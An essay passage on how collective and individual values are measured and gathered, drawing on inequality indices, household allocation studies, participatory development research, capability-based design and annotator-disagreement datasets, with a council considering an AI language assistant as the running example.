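These descriptions need not lead to different decisions. All four writers could want the council to help the families organise and could object if it ignored the two people who lost. *Individualism and the Capability Approach* (2020) brings the two sides close together by arguing for recognising capabilities that arise at the collective level "without necessarily sacrificing the primary focus on individual capabilities". Volkert's terms are probably the clearest for a council, because they separate what the association can do from what each member gains. Robeyns's terms have the advantage that movements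 already use them.

The substantive disagreement is whether something can be good for a group when it is good for none of its members. Ethical individualists say it cannot. Deneulin and D'Amato treat groups as valuable in themselves, so they can count a gain to the group separately from gains to its members, and perhaps let it outweigh a loss to one of them. More facts about how groups shape people's values and freedoms would not settle this, since both sides can accept those facts.

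A second disagreement is about authority. Suppose the association votes by thirty families to ten to release all the recordings, including the stories that one woman wants to keep private. Sen and Alkire would ask how the release affects her. D'Amato's theory allows deferring to a group's decision even when this somewhat reduces individual freedom, so the vote could be a reason to release her stories even if she objects. An ethical individualist might also accept the result if the families had agreed to decide such things by vote and she had been free to withhold her stories. The council would then need to know whether she really had that choice, which it can't learn from the vote count.

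## Inequality hidden by averages and group votes

Alkire objects that a statement about a group can hide the members who lose, and the objection also applies to numbers. A single value for a whole group is usually either the average of the members' scores or the majority's position, and each discards different information. Asking every member separately avoids both problems, but the answers can still mislead if people have learned to expect little.

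### What an average leaves out

Suppose the council can pay for one new health service in a hamlet of ten adults. Option X is a video service that works well for the five people with fast connections and hardly at all for the other five. Option Y is a plain telephone line. The council scores each person's access to health advice from 0 to 10. Under X, the five people with fast connections score 9 and the other five score 1. Under Y, everyone scores 4.5. The mean is 5 for X and 4.5 for Y, so a council that compares means chooses X. As with the language tool, the mean hides the spread, since nobody's score under X is close to 5.

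In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a measure that takes the spread of scores into account. He asked what score, if everybody had it, would be exactly as good as the actual unequal scores, and called the answer the equally distributed equivalent (EDE). It depends on how much the evaluator dislikes inequality, which she expresses as a number ε of zero or more:

EDE = ((x₁^(1−ε) + x₂^(1−ε) + … + xₙ^(1−ε)) / n)^(1/(1−ε))

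Here x₁ is the first person's score and n is the number of people. At ε = 1 the exponent would require dividing by zero, so the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores, replaces the formula.

| Aversion to inequality (ε) | Option X | Option Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the ordinary mean) | 5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 1 (the geometric mean) | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Very large | close to 1 | 4.5 |

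An evaluator with ε = 1 considers X and a service that gives everyone a 3 equally good, even though the second has a total of 30 rather than 50. Atkinson's index of inequality is the share of the total she would give up for equality, here 40%. The ranking of X and Y reverses when ε is about 0.26, so even someone with a mild dislike of inequality would choose Y. The geometric mean ranks options in the same order as the Nash product, and as ε grows the measure approaches maximin.

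The council still has to choose ε, which is a value judgement. It also needs scores with a real zero. On a scale from 20 to 30, X would give people 29 or 21 and Y would give everyone 24.5. The geometric mean of X would then be about 24.7, so X would win with ε still at 1.

The best-known use of Atkinson's measure is in the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income into one score per country. Burchardt and Hick (2017) note in *Inequality and the Capability Approach* that the index rests on country averages, though the annual reports also include an inequality-adjusted version. That version calculates Atkinson's measure for each of the three dimensions with ε = 1, lowers the country's score on each dimension by the resulting percentage, and takes the geometric mean of the three lowered scores. A country whose schooling scores looked like option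 X would lose 40% of its schooling score.

Because the adjustment treats each dimension separately, it can't show whether the same people do badly in all of them. Suppose half of one country's people score 9 for both health and schooling and the other half score 1 for both. In a second country, half the people score 9 for health and 1 for schooling, and the other half the reverse. Both countries get the same adjusted scores. The income figures generally come from surveys that divide each household's income or spending equally among its members, so the adjustment also leaves out any inequality between husband and wife.

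Burchardt and Hick observe that researchers who use the capability approach have mostly counted people below some minimum and said little about the rest of the distribution. Such counts also lose information. One country might ensure that nearly everyone can read but allow wide gaps in learning above that level, while another has more people who can't read but smaller gaps overall.

### Inequality between and within groups

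Suppose five of the ten people in the hamlet live on the hill and five by the river. Under option X, three of the hill residents score 9 and two score 1, while two of the river residents score 9 and three score 1. The means are 5.8 on the hill and 4.2 by the river. A council that saw only these means would see a modest gap between the two groups and miss the 8-point gap between residents within each group.

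Economists can work out how much of the total inequality such a comparison leaves out. A convenient measure is the mean log deviation, L, which is the average of ln(m/x) over everybody, where x is a person's score and m is the overall mean. It ranks distributions in the same order as Atkinson's index with ε = 1, and it splits exactly into two parts:

L = Σ p_g L_g + Σ p_g ln(m/m_g)

Here p_g is the share of people in group g, L_g is the inequality among that group's members, and m_g is the group's mean. The first sum is inequality within groups and the second is inequality between them. For option X, L is about 0.51. The gap between hill and river accounts for 0.013 of that, or 2.5%, so the two group averages leave out the other 97.5%.

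*Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures* (2026) explains that inequality between groups and inequality within them can both matter only when there are at least three people, because splitting two people leaves each alone in a group. The Gini coefficient, the most familiar measure of income inequality, generally leaves a remainder beyond these two parts when the groups' ranges overlap, as they do here.

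Inequality between countries can also fall while inequality within them rises. Burchardt and Hick quote the economist François Bourguignon's complaint that rising inequality within countries has drawn attention away from an undeniable fall in global inequality. Someone who followed only national averages would have seen the global improvement but not the growing inequality within countries.

### Votes that count communities

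Suppose three hamlets with five adults each decide whether the assistant should replace the nurse's weekly visit. Two hamlets vote 3–2 in favour, and the third votes 5–0 against. If each hamlet casts one vote, the proposal wins two to one, although 9 of the 15 residents oppose it. Counting by neighbourhood reversed the town's majority for caution in the same way.

A two-to-one vote among the hamlets could mean as few as 6 supporters, as here, or as many as 12, if everyone in two hamlets and two people in the third supported the proposal. A council that received only the hamlets' votes could not tell a proposal that 60% of residents oppose from one that 80% support.

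With more and larger groups, the minimum support a proposal needs falls towards a quarter of all members, since it can pass with just over half the members in just over half the groups. With 101 groups of 101 people, 2,601 supporters out of 10,201 would be enough.

Counting by group can protect a small community, but these hamlets are the same size. The opponents in the third hamlet gain nothing from being unanimous, because it would have cast the same vote if only three of them had objected. They may all have objected because their hamlet is farthest from the clinic, but the result does not include that reason.

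The council could require a majority of residents as well as a majority of hamlets, much as Switzerland requires majorities of both voters and cantons to amend its constitution. The proposal would then fail, but so would some changes that most residents want. The proposal would also score zero on the group-aware consensus measure from Anthropic's consultation, which multiplies the groups' levels of agreement (0.6 × 0.6 × 0). It would still score zero if everyone in the first two hamlets, two-thirds of all residents, supported it.

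### Contentment and low expectations

Suppose the council stops using averages and group votes and instead asks each resident how satisfied they are with their access to health advice. One woman's access is 2 out of 10, but she says she is satisfied because she never expected better. A man whose access is 8 complains because he expected 9. If the council spends its money on the least satisfied residents, the money will go to him rather than to her.

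Sen and Nussbaum think such adaptive preferences are common, especially among the most deprived people. Sen's evidence includes a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people there. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. They then protested to local officials and asked for clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

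Sen and Nussbaum would therefore measure capabilities, not contentment. A doctor who examined the widows could have found illnesses that they did not report.

Critics call this paternalism. If an evaluator may disregard a poor woman's statement that she is content, the evaluator's own idea of a good life can replace hers, and women in poor countries have faced such judgements more often than rich men have. The philosopher Uma Narayan (2002) discusses veiled women in a Sufi community in Delhi who told researchers that veiling was uncomfortable and restrictive but gave them standing in their community. Narayan argues that they were choosing among limited options and knew what they were giving up. An outsider who treated the choice as a product of conditioning would be wrong about them and might take away something they valued.

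Nussbaum replies that she wants governments to secure capabilities and leave people free to decide whether to use them. For example, a woman with a clinic nearby can choose not to go. This answers part of the criticism, but someone still has to decide which capabilities deserve public money.

The charge seems stronger when an evaluator overrides a request than when she only looks for a need that nobody has reported. The Calcutta figures would give a council good reason to send a doctor to the widows, but no reason to ignore what the widows asked for. The women in Andhra Pradesh changed their demands once they had more information and a chance to talk. This is better evidence of adaptation than an outsider's opinion that they ought to have been unhappy, although a critic could say that the programme had shaped their new views too.

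### Inside the household

Families are the clearest example of what happens when researchers treat a group as one unit. Economists long used the unitary model, in which a household acts as if it had a single set of preferences. Official poverty figures still usually assume that household members share everything equally.

In "Gender and Cooperative Conflicts" (1990), Sen argued that family members all gain by cooperating but have conflicting interests in how to divide the gains. The division depends partly on how each would manage if cooperation broke down. Suppose a couple can have 20 units together, while alone he would have 8 and she would have 2. If they split the gain of 10 equally, he ends up with 13 and she with 7. If she finds paid work and could manage 6 alone, the gain from cooperating is 6, and an equal split gives him 11 and her 9. The household's total is 20 and its average is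 10 in both cases.

Sen added that perceptions matter. A person tends to get less if she puts little value on her own interests, and more if the family thinks she contributes a lot. Cash wages are easier to notice than cooking or child care, so a wife's unpaid work may count for less than it should. He also suggested that a woman in rural India might answer a question about her own welfare by describing her family's. The economist Bina Agarwal (1997) was less convinced that women misjudge their interests. She argued that a wife may go along with an unequal division because she has nowhere else to go, and that women often resist in ways outsiders don't notice. If Agarwal is right, better information would help such a wife less than an income or a home of her own.

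*How Serious Is the Neglect of Intra-Household Inequality?* (Haddad and Kanbur, 1990) estimates the error that comes from ignoring inequality within households. Using data from the Philippines on each person's food intake relative to their needs, Haddad and Kanbur compared inequality and poverty among individuals with the figures that result when every member of a household is assigned the household's average. Using the averages led to errors of 30% or more in the levels of inequality and poverty, but hardly changed the differences between socio-economic groups. They concluded that a government should pay for costly individual surveys if it needs accurate levels, but may not need them if it only wants to compare groups.

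Unequal portions are not always unfair, since people who do heavy work need more food. Haddad, Kanbur and Bouis (1995) studied 455 Philippine households and adjusted each member's calorie needs for activity. After this adjustment, household members shared the calorie shortfall fairly equally, in both poorer and richer households. This seriously qualifies claims about unequal feeding, at least in that sample. But people can get enough calories and still lack important nutrients. In Bangladesh, males and females met similar proportions of their calorie needs, but there were marked gaps between them for several nutrients.

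Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2019), in *Most of Africa's Nutritionally Deprived Women and Children are Not Found in Poor Households*, asked whether aid to poor households would reach the people who need it. They compared women's and children's nutrition across sub-Saharan Africa with their households' wealth and consumption. About three-quarters of underweight women and undernourished children lived outside the poorest 20% of households, and about half lived outside the poorest 40%. If undernutrition were unrelated to household wealth, those figures would be about 80% and 60%. Choosing households by wealth therefore finds undernourished people only a little better than choosing at random.

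Unequal sharing may explain only part of this result, because a child in a comfortable household can also lose weight from dirty water or repeated infections, and surveys measure wealth imperfectly. The finding is stronger evidence that household figures fail to identify undernourished people than that families divide their food unequally.

### Measuring one person at a time

Later studies have tried to measure the division directly. *Intrahousehold Allocation of Public and Private Goods and Poverty Measurement* (Palacios-Lopez, Gaddis and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank survey of about 1,000 households in Bangladesh. Interviewers recorded the weights of the previous day's meals and each person's portion, who wore which clothes, who used which belongings and who slept in which room. On average, a man consumed 29% of his household's resources, a woman 24% and a child 19%. The survey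 counted some things, such as cleaning utensils and bank fees, as equally shared, so the true gaps could be wider. Children's smaller shares may partly reflect smaller needs.

Few countries can afford such a survey, so economists usually estimate the shares from goods that surveys record separately for men, women and children, such as clothing. They look at how the fraction of the household's budget spent on each group's clothing changes as the budget grows. If everyone's demand for clothing responds in the same way to changes in their own resources, these changes are proportional to the resources each group receives. For example, changes in the ratio 3:2:1 would mean that the men had half the resources, the women a third and the children a sixth.

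Palacios-Lopez and colleagues checked this method against what they had measured. With clothing, it estimated shares of 30% for a man, 21% for a woman and 20% for a child, which were close, although the women's share was three points too low. Estimates based on other goods were less accurate, with transport spending putting a man's share at 36%. The method also predicted too little variation between households, so it is more reliable for national averages than for finding the families that divide resources most unequally.

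Aminjonov, Bargain and Colacce (2025) applied the clothing method to 45 countries and about 2.4 million people in *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Child Poverty in Consumption*. They estimate that women receive about a fifth less than men on average, with a significant gap in 23 of the countries. At a poverty line of $3.20 a day, 29.5% of women and 18.5% of men were poor. Differences within households accounted for 13% to 32% of global inequality in consumption, depending on the measure. Estimates for children depend heavily on assumptions. Without an adjustment for needs, children's poverty rate was about two and a half times women's, but the two rates were close when the researchers allowed for children's smaller needs and for siblings who share clothes.

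Most regional studies find similar inequality. *Hidden Disparities* (2025) estimates that men in West Africa's monetary union receive 12% to 22% more than women, except in Niger, and that children's share falls as the proportion of girls rises.

Household averages can give the right poverty rate while misidentifying who is poor. Suppose the poverty line is 5, and one couple has 7 and 4 while another has 6 and 3. The people with 4 and 3 are poor. If we assign each person their couple's average, both people in the first couple have 5.5 and both in the second have 4.5. The count is still two, but it now includes the person with 6 and leaves out the person with 4. *Inequality, Poverty and the Intra-Household Allocation of Consumption in Senegal* (De Vreyer and Lambert, 2020) reports a similar result. Inequality within households accounted for 14% of total inequality, and taking it into account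 barely changed the overall poverty rate but did change who counted as poor. In Bangladesh, about a third of poor individuals live in households that are not poor, according to *Sharing the Pie* (Brown, Calvi and Penglase, 2021).

Klasen and Lahoti (2021) use Indian data in *How Serious is the Neglect of Intra-Household Inequality in Multidimensional Poverty and Inequality Analyses?* to show that the direction of the error also depends on how a measure turns individual facts into a household score. If a household counts as educated as long as one member is, the measure misses a wife who never went to school. If a household counts as undernourished as long as one member is, the measure overstates the number of undernourished people. Inequality within households made up about 30% of total inequality in their data.

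Even these studies rely partly on averages. Aminjonov and colleagues can estimate what the women in a household receive in total, but not what each woman receives. They have to assume that a young wife receives the same share as her mother-in-law, and a daughter the same share as her brother. Their results can reveal a gap between men and women, but they hide inequality among the women, just as the older figures hid inequality between husband and wife.

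### Gaps that individual figures miss

Stewart worried that figures about individuals can, conversely, hide horizontal inequalities, the gaps between groups that she linked to violent conflict. Burchardt and Hick use "vertical inequality" for the gap between people at the top and bottom of a distribution, regardless of which groups they belong to.

Suppose that under option X all five people who score 9 live on the hill and all five who score 1 live by the river. The mean is still 5, Atkinson's measure is still 3, and the mean log deviation is still 0.51, the same as in the earlier hamlet, where the high and low scores were mixed. These measures don't depend on who has which score. But all the inequality is now between the groups, and the river residents could reasonably suspect that somebody planned the service without them.

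Splitting total inequality into parts does not always reveal such a problem. Suppose a minority of 10 people in a town of 100 all score 5. Of the other 90, half score 15 and half score 5. The minority's average is half the majority's, and none of its members has reached 15. But inequality between the two groups accounts for only 12% of the total, partly because the minority is small. A council that took the 12% to mean that group membership hardly matters would miss what may be a complete barrier.

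Stewart gives Chiapas, in southern Mexico, as an example of the consequences. The state's illiteracy rate was more than twice the national rate, and speakers of indigenous languages had much lower incomes and school attendance than the state's other residents. They also had the poorest land and very little political influence. In 1994 the Zapatista movement began an armed rebellion there. Stewart thinks conflict becomes likely when cultural differences coincide with large economic or political inequalities, so her comparisons of groups include jobs in the police, army and civil service as well as income and health. She does not think that such inequalities always lead to violence, or that cultural differences alone often do.

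The two kinds of inequality need not change together. Burchardt and Hick describe sociologist Göran Therborn's finding that inequalities of respect and status based on group membership have narrowed while economic inequalities have grown. A government could therefore close the average gap between two ethnic groups while the gap between rich and poor widened within each group.

The choice of measure depends on what the council wants to find out. If it wants to know which residents still can't get health advice, it needs each person's score, and it might respond by improving those residents' connections. If it wants to know whether the assistant serves speakers of the minority language worse than everyone else, it needs to compare group averages, and it might respond by asking the supplier to improve how the assistant handles that language. To calculate both, the council needs individual answers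 recorded with each person's language, because it can't recover individual scores from group averages.

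## Collecting values from communities

Someone has to collect the individual answers that the council needs. Suppose the supplier sends two designers to spend a week with the farm families, and they return with one sentence: "The community wants an assistant that speaks its language and keeps its stories alive." That may be true of most of the families, but it leaves out the interpreter, who would lose her work at the clinic, and the woman who doesn't want outsiders to hear her family's stories. The designers could have left these two out when they decided who belonged to the community, chose people to speak for it, held the meeting, wrote their summary, or turned the summary into software requirements.

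Development agencies have made visits like this for decades. In *Localizing Development*, Mansuri and Rao (2013) report that the World Bank alone allocated almost $85 billion over ten years to projects in which local people help plan or manage the work. Researchers have studied many such projects, and their findings are a good guide to what the designers should expect.

### Who belongs and who speaks for them

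The designers need a list of members before they can invite anyone. The association's list is the easiest to get, but it omits the interpreter, who moved to town years ago. Leßmann and Roche distinguish between groups people identify with and groups outsiders assign them to. If the designers invite only those who consider themselves part of the community, they may miss a grandson who understands the language but is embarrassed to speak it. If they decide for themselves who belongs, they may include people who resent being counted as members. Neither method is a good test of who has something at stake, because the interpreter would lose her fees whether or not she counted as a member.

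Guijt and Shah (1998), in *Myth of Community*, collected practitioners' accounts of how such projects treated women and men. They found that projects simplified the differences within communities, misunderstood who held power, and avoided or ignored conflicts. The book's introductory chapter, *Waking up to power, conflict and process* (1998), lists differences of age, wealth, religion, caste, ethnicity and, above all, gender. According to a review of the book, Guijt and Shah blamed these failures partly on the agencies' focus on poverty. Staff classified people as above or below a poverty line. This left some room for caste and economic differences but little for gender, so a project trying to reach the poor could treat a husband and wife as one poor household.

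Some projects also choose communities that look united. The anthropologist David Mosse worked as a consultant on a British-funded farming project that began in 1992 among the Bhil people of western India. His *Authority, Gender and Knowledge* lists what the staff looked for in the first villages: small size, social homogeneity, no known factions, supportive leaders, and a willingness to host the team. These criteria were sensible for people still learning the work, but a method that goes smoothly in such villages has not yet faced much disagreement. A supplier that tried out its consultation on the most welcoming community would have the same problem.

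Relying on representatives narrows the group further. By custom, only the oldest man in each of the forty farmhouses speaks at meetings. If four adults live in each house, the designers can hear from at most 40 of 160 people, none of them women. They would record a woman who disagrees with her father-in-law as agreeing with him.

### What people say at a meeting

Mosse's team used participatory rural appraisal, a set of group exercises in which villagers map their land, rank trees by usefulness or chart the months when they borrow money. Eight to ten outsiders stayed in a village for up to four days. In the first village, in Rajasthan, farmers marked places where soil conservation might help and worked out the labour needed. In the second, in Madhya Pradesh, the villagers refused to cooperate, and the team left after a day. People in the project area often feared that outsiders had come for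 their land, and a phrase like "forestry development" could alarm them, because earlier "development" had meant dams, tree plantations and industry.

Mosse thought that the two visits had more in common than their results suggested. He argued that people construct local knowledge in a particular setting, rather than already having it ready to be collected, and that at a public event their relationships with one another affect what they construct. *Can the Experience of Participatory Development Help Think Critically* (Mosse, 2018) describes how the exercises suited the men who headed lineages and how influential people could get their private interests recorded as public needs. Women, old people and those of low status had little voice. The exercises also favoured knowledge that people could put into words, although much of what farmers knew lay in how they worked.

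Villagers also learned what kind of answer the project could use. Mosse says the exercises helped people acquire "planning knowledge" more than express their own, and this let them present themselves as proper beneficiaries with appropriate needs. Mansuri and Rao found only a few studies that measured the influence of facilitators, the staff who run such sessions. In those studies, facilitators strongly affected the preferences people stated, and people often said what they thought the facilitators wanted to hear. If the two designers arrive with a demonstration of a speaking assistant, the families will probably ask for one, even if a second interpreter at the clinic would help them more.

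One part of the project is especially relevant to AI developers because it relied on paired comparisons, the kind of judgement annotators make to train a reward model. Farmers grew new crop varieties in their own fields and compared them. Some varieties did well at first, but after five years impact studies found that they had almost disappeared and that farmers had gone back to their old ones. Mosse attributes this to the trials separating farmers' judgements from the rest of their lives, including their debts, family obligations, seed supply and months away as migrant workers. The farmers could have been right about which variety yielded more and still have had good reasons not to grow it. Similarly, a grandmother might truthfully pick the clearer of two voices for the assistant but never use it, because she shares a phone with her son and doesn't want him to hear about her symptoms.

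This is one project, described by someone who worked on it, so it can't show how common these problems are.

### Who gains from participation

Elite capture occurs when a community's better-off or more powerful members direct a project towards what they want. Mansuri and Rao reviewed almost 500 studies of participatory projects and of the transfer of powers to local governments. They concentrated on induced participation, which governments and donors organise, rather than the organic kind that citizens start themselves. A consultation organised by a supplier is also induced participation.

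On balance, they found, participants are richer, better educated, higher in status, better connected and more often male than non-participants. Poor people often benefit less, because decisions about resources usually reflect what elites prefer. Elite capture tends to be worse in places that are remote, poor, less literate or sharply divided by caste, race or gender. Project rules can add to the problem. A large sum of money attracts the better-off, and requiring participants to pay part of the cost tends to exclude the poorest. When communities have to compete for funds, the weakest may get nothing. Companies that plan to build language tools for whichever communities apply risk the same result.

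The review found some benefits from involving communities, so it does not show that outsiders should decide everything. The few studies that compared infrastructure managed by communities with similar projects run by government departments found that community involvement seemed to improve construction and maintenance. Community health groups achieved almost nothing alone, but they made investments in trained staff and better clinics considerably more effective. People were also more satisfied with decisions they had taken part in, even when the result wasn't what they had asked for. That satisfaction has some value to them, but it also means that the council could not use a satisfaction survey after the consultation to find out whose preferences had prevailed.

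Getting more people to attend a meeting may not change what is decided. Sheely (2015) reports a randomised experiment in Kenya in which an environmental organisation encouraged people to come to a local government planning meeting. Many more came, but the government was no more likely to adopt the projects that citizens requested, or those that the organisation preferred. The final allocations did depart from people's requests in a different way, which Sheely takes as a sign that elites adapted to the larger turnout. The experiment covers one kind of meeting in one country, but the supplier still should not present high attendance as evidence that the attendees decided anything.

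### From the summary to the software

After the meeting, the designers have to write something their employer can use. *Reflections on 'participation' as development practice*, which examines the same Indian project, concludes that participation in official programmes has more to do with how a project is presented than with how it operates. A project idea becomes more stable as more interests depend on it. Mansuri and Rao found a related problem in the World Bank's planning documents, where projects in very different countries had strikingly similar descriptions and staff had often copied the wording from one to another. A supplier that has already promised the council a language tool has a similar reason to prefer a summary in which the community asks for one.

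Designers then have to turn the summary into requirements. A common method is Ibo van de Poel's value hierarchy, which Maocheia-Ricci and Law (2026) describe in *Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies*. Designers first turn each value into a norm, such as a goal or a limit, and then turn the norm into specific requirements.

The value "keep our stories alive" could reasonably lead to the norm "the assistant should know the families' stories" and the requirement "include every recording in the training data". It could also reasonably lead to the norm "each family decides who hears its stories" and the requirement "use a recording only with that family's permission". The first requirement overrides a member who wants her stories kept private, while the second protects her. By choosing between them, the designers settle a conflict between members,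 perhaps without knowing it exists.

### Three capability-based methods

Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Envisioning Communities*, use the capability approach to design a method that pays more attention to individuals. Their Participatory Approach to enable Capabilities in communiTies (PACT) is meant for projects that claim to use AI for social good. They reject judging a project only by its total net benefit, because adding up benefits and harms can easily favour majorities. In their view, a project contributes to social good only if it takes concrete steps towards enabling every member of the affected community to live in ways they have reason to value.

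Under PACT, designers and their first partners identify every group the project will affect and try to include at least one person from each as a partner or adviser. They pay or otherwise reward these people, consult them throughout, and give community representatives the power to end the project. The community, not the designers, decides which capabilities to aim for and whether the system has achieved them.

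Bondi and colleagues also respond to the objection that the capability approach neglects groups and social structures. They say that what a person can do depends largely on her social environment, including the groups she belongs to, relations between groups, and institutions. Anyone evaluating her capabilities therefore has to study these things. This response is close to Sen's reply to his critics, and neither would satisfy someone who thinks that a group matters apart from its members. Bondi and colleagues say explicitly that each individual's capabilities are ends and never just means to someone else's welfare.

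They also cover conflict in more detail than the other two proposals do. They expect trade-offs within groups as well as between them. They distrust simple voting because most of a community might approve a polluting factory over the objections of the people living where it would be built. They prefer moderated deliberation, helped by tools such as Polis, hoping to find decisions that everyone can reasonably accept. They also suggest panels for people policymakers usually leave out.

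If no such agreement exists, the project may have to end. One of their examples is a community that accepts elephant hunting and a team that wants to stop poaching. Ending a project is reasonable when outsiders brought it, but harder to defend when community members need different things. Ending the language project would protect the interpreter but leave the grandmother unable to describe her symptoms. Including one person from each group also brings back the problem of representatives. If speakers of the language get one seat, the father who wants his children to hear it every day is more likely to take it than the woman who wants her recordings left alone.

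Capability sensitive design, which Naomi Jacobs proposed in 2020, starts from a fixed list, Nussbaum's ten capabilities. It adapts value sensitive design, an older method in which designers study the relevant values and stakeholders, do research with the people concerned, and examine the technology itself. Critics had objected that the older method gives designers no moral standard of their own and leaves them with whatever values their stakeholders hold. Jacobs uses the capabilities as that standard.

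The list would rule out the custom about who speaks at meetings, even if every family defended it, because Nussbaum's capability of control over one's environment includes political participation, and each person is entitled to it. Maocheia-Ricci and Law report that few projects have used the method so far. One applied it to turning farm waste into fuels and other products. Another, in which both of them took part, produced a version called CSD-Cascade. Designers using it identify a community, reword the capabilities to suit that community, and use interviews and workshops to find out which ones people lack or consider most urgent. They also trace how losing one capability can damage others and how gaining one can secure others.

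This version combines both levels, since the capabilities belong to individuals but the community rewords them. The method traces connections between capabilities more carefully than conflicts between people, and the outline Maocheia-Ricci and Law give has no step for members who disagree about the rewording. For example, Nussbaum's list includes affiliation, which the father might want reworded as "passing our language on" and the woman with the recordings as "keeping family matters in the family".

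In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) propose an internal company audit of how a system affects the capabilities on Nussbaum's list, rather than starting by asking a community for its values. The auditors ask which conversion factors users need and how the developers have dealt with them. Conversion factors are the personal, social and environmental conditions that let someone turn a resource into a real opportunity.

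They illustrate this with a company that uses AI to select diabetic patients for free meal deliveries. If the developers assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, the meals will be useless to people in insecure housing. If they discard scanned medical records because they are harder to process, they may exclude patients from poorly served areas. Under the proposal, developers would document how they built the system, and software would flag passages that involve conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists would then interpret these passages and discuss changes with the developers.

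An audit like this could identify people who never came to the meeting, such as a grandmother who can't read the language the assistant writes in. It records individual circumstances and doesn't require anyone to speak for the community. But it helps little when members want incompatible things. The auditors could report that the tool helps the grandmother and costs the interpreter her income, but somebody else would have to decide what to do about it.

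### Disagreement inside demographic groups

AI developers more often collect values from large demographic categories than from communities. For example, they might ask what women, Indians or people over sixty think of a chatbot's answers. Several projects have gathered data on how much people within these categories agree.

For the DICES dataset, Aroyo and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether conversations with a chatbot were safe. In one part, 123 American raters all judged the same 350 conversations. In the other, 173 raters from the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. Many annotation projects collect only a few ratings per item, but with this many, researchers can see whether the women or the Indian raters disagreed among themselves.

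Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) developed GRASP, a method for analysing data of this kind. It compares agreement among a group's members to their agreement with outsiders. They applied it to safety ratings of chatbot conversations and to judgements of offensive social media posts, and found that some groups had a distinct perspective, but which groups did depended on the task. A group can have a distinct perspective even if its members agree little with one another. For example, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, a group's members might agree with one another at 0.24 and with outsiders at 0.20. The ratio is 1.2, so the group stands out, but agreement among its members is still low.

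The amount of variation within groups depends on the question, and it is easy to underestimate. Suppose that 60% of women and 50% of men call a conversation unsafe, with equal numbers of each. If we score each "unsafe" as 1 and each "safe" as 0, this ten-point gap accounts for only 1% of the variance in the ratings, and the other 99% lies among women and among men. Even if the figures were 80% and 20%, 64% of the variance would lie within the two groups.

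*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski et al., 2023) tested whether knowing annotators' demographic groups helped a model predict their individual judgements of toxic content. Adding this information to a model that already learned from each annotator's ratings did not significantly improve its predictions.

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers from 1 to 100. The researchers linked these ratings to a survey of each participant. Participants wrote their own questions, so two people from the same country may give different ratings because their values differ or just because they asked about different things.

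Zhang, Milli and colleagues built the Community Alignment dataset in 2025, with almost 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries. They had first surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and found that people's preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 leading models. If all the answers on offer reflect similar values, annotators can't show that they differ and may appear to agree more than they do, so the researchers generated answers that were unlike one another. Mosse's villagers had a similar problem when they could choose only among the kinds of help that the project provided.

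These datasets describe categories of people who mostly don't know one another. Members of a language community might agree more than a random set of women over sixty because they talk to each other, or they might only appear to agree more because some of them stay quiet.

### A people's authority over its records

Consulting only individuals also carries a risk. The supplier, which needs recordings from thirty families, could ignore the association and offer each family a small payment separately. Thirty might accept, and each might give valid consent to the use of its own recordings. But together they would have decided who controls a machine that speaks the language, and the other ten families would have had no say.

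Advocates of indigenous data governance want to prevent this. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). They complement an earlier set of principles that encouraged researchers to make data easy to find and reuse. Easy reuse helps science, but a people that has lost land and records to outsiders may reasonably want control over its data before others reuse it.

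A dispute in Arizona shows how individual consent can fail. Starting in 1990, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai tribe, who understood it was for diabetes research. The consent forms were broadly worded, and scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the migration of the tribe's ancestors. The migration research conflicted with the tribe's account of its origins, which affected even members who had never given blood. In 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and to return the samples.

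Collective control can also help a community build its own tools. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of recorded speech from roughly 2,500 people in ten days and used it to develop speech recognition for the Māori language. It has kept control of the recordings under a licence based on the Māori idea of guardianship, instead of handing them to outside technology companies.

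An ethical individualist can accept much of this argument. One family has almost no power to bargain with a supplier, while an association that can withhold all the recordings has considerable power. As with self-determination, each member also has an interest in not living under arrangements that outsiders made. These reasons are strongest when the community refuses outsiders something. They are weaker when the association wants to release a member's recordings against her will, because her refusal doesn't reduce the other families' control over their own recordings.

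The CARE principles recognise both collective and individual rights to free, prior and informed consent, but they include no procedure for resolving conflicts between the two. One solution is to require both kinds of consent, so that the supplier could use a recording only if the association had agreed to the project and the family concerned had agreed to the use of that recording. The woman could then keep her stories private even if the association voted to release everything, and the supplier could not bypass the association by paying families separately.

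The drawback of requiring both is that a grandmother who wants to contribute her recordings so that she can talk to the clinic will have to wait if the association refuses. Her claim seems stronger for recordings that concern only her than for those that include other people's stories. If the association refused for years while she went without care, it would be hard to tell her that its authority benefited her.

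### Protecting members who disagree

The designers could begin by holding separate sessions, perhaps for women, younger people and those who have moved to town, and by offering private interviews. Mosse's account of public meetings supports this. But separate sessions are not enough, because a young wife may be no freer to speak in front of her mother-in-law than in front of the men, and a facilitator can influence a small group as easily as a large one. Cornwall (2003) suggests that making a real difference may depend on challenging built-in assumptions about gender and power.

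The evidence for reserved seats is stronger. India reserves seats and presidencies on village councils for women and disadvantaged groups, and Mansuri and Rao judge the effects broadly positive. The quotas gave politicians more reason to serve these groups, and women who had held a reserved seat were more likely to run later for an unreserved one. But the changes took time, and they found almost no evidence on whether similar rules work in community projects. A week of consultation with two seats reserved for women should not be expected to have the same effects as years of elections. If the association will manage the language tool long term, reserving seats on its committee would make more sense.

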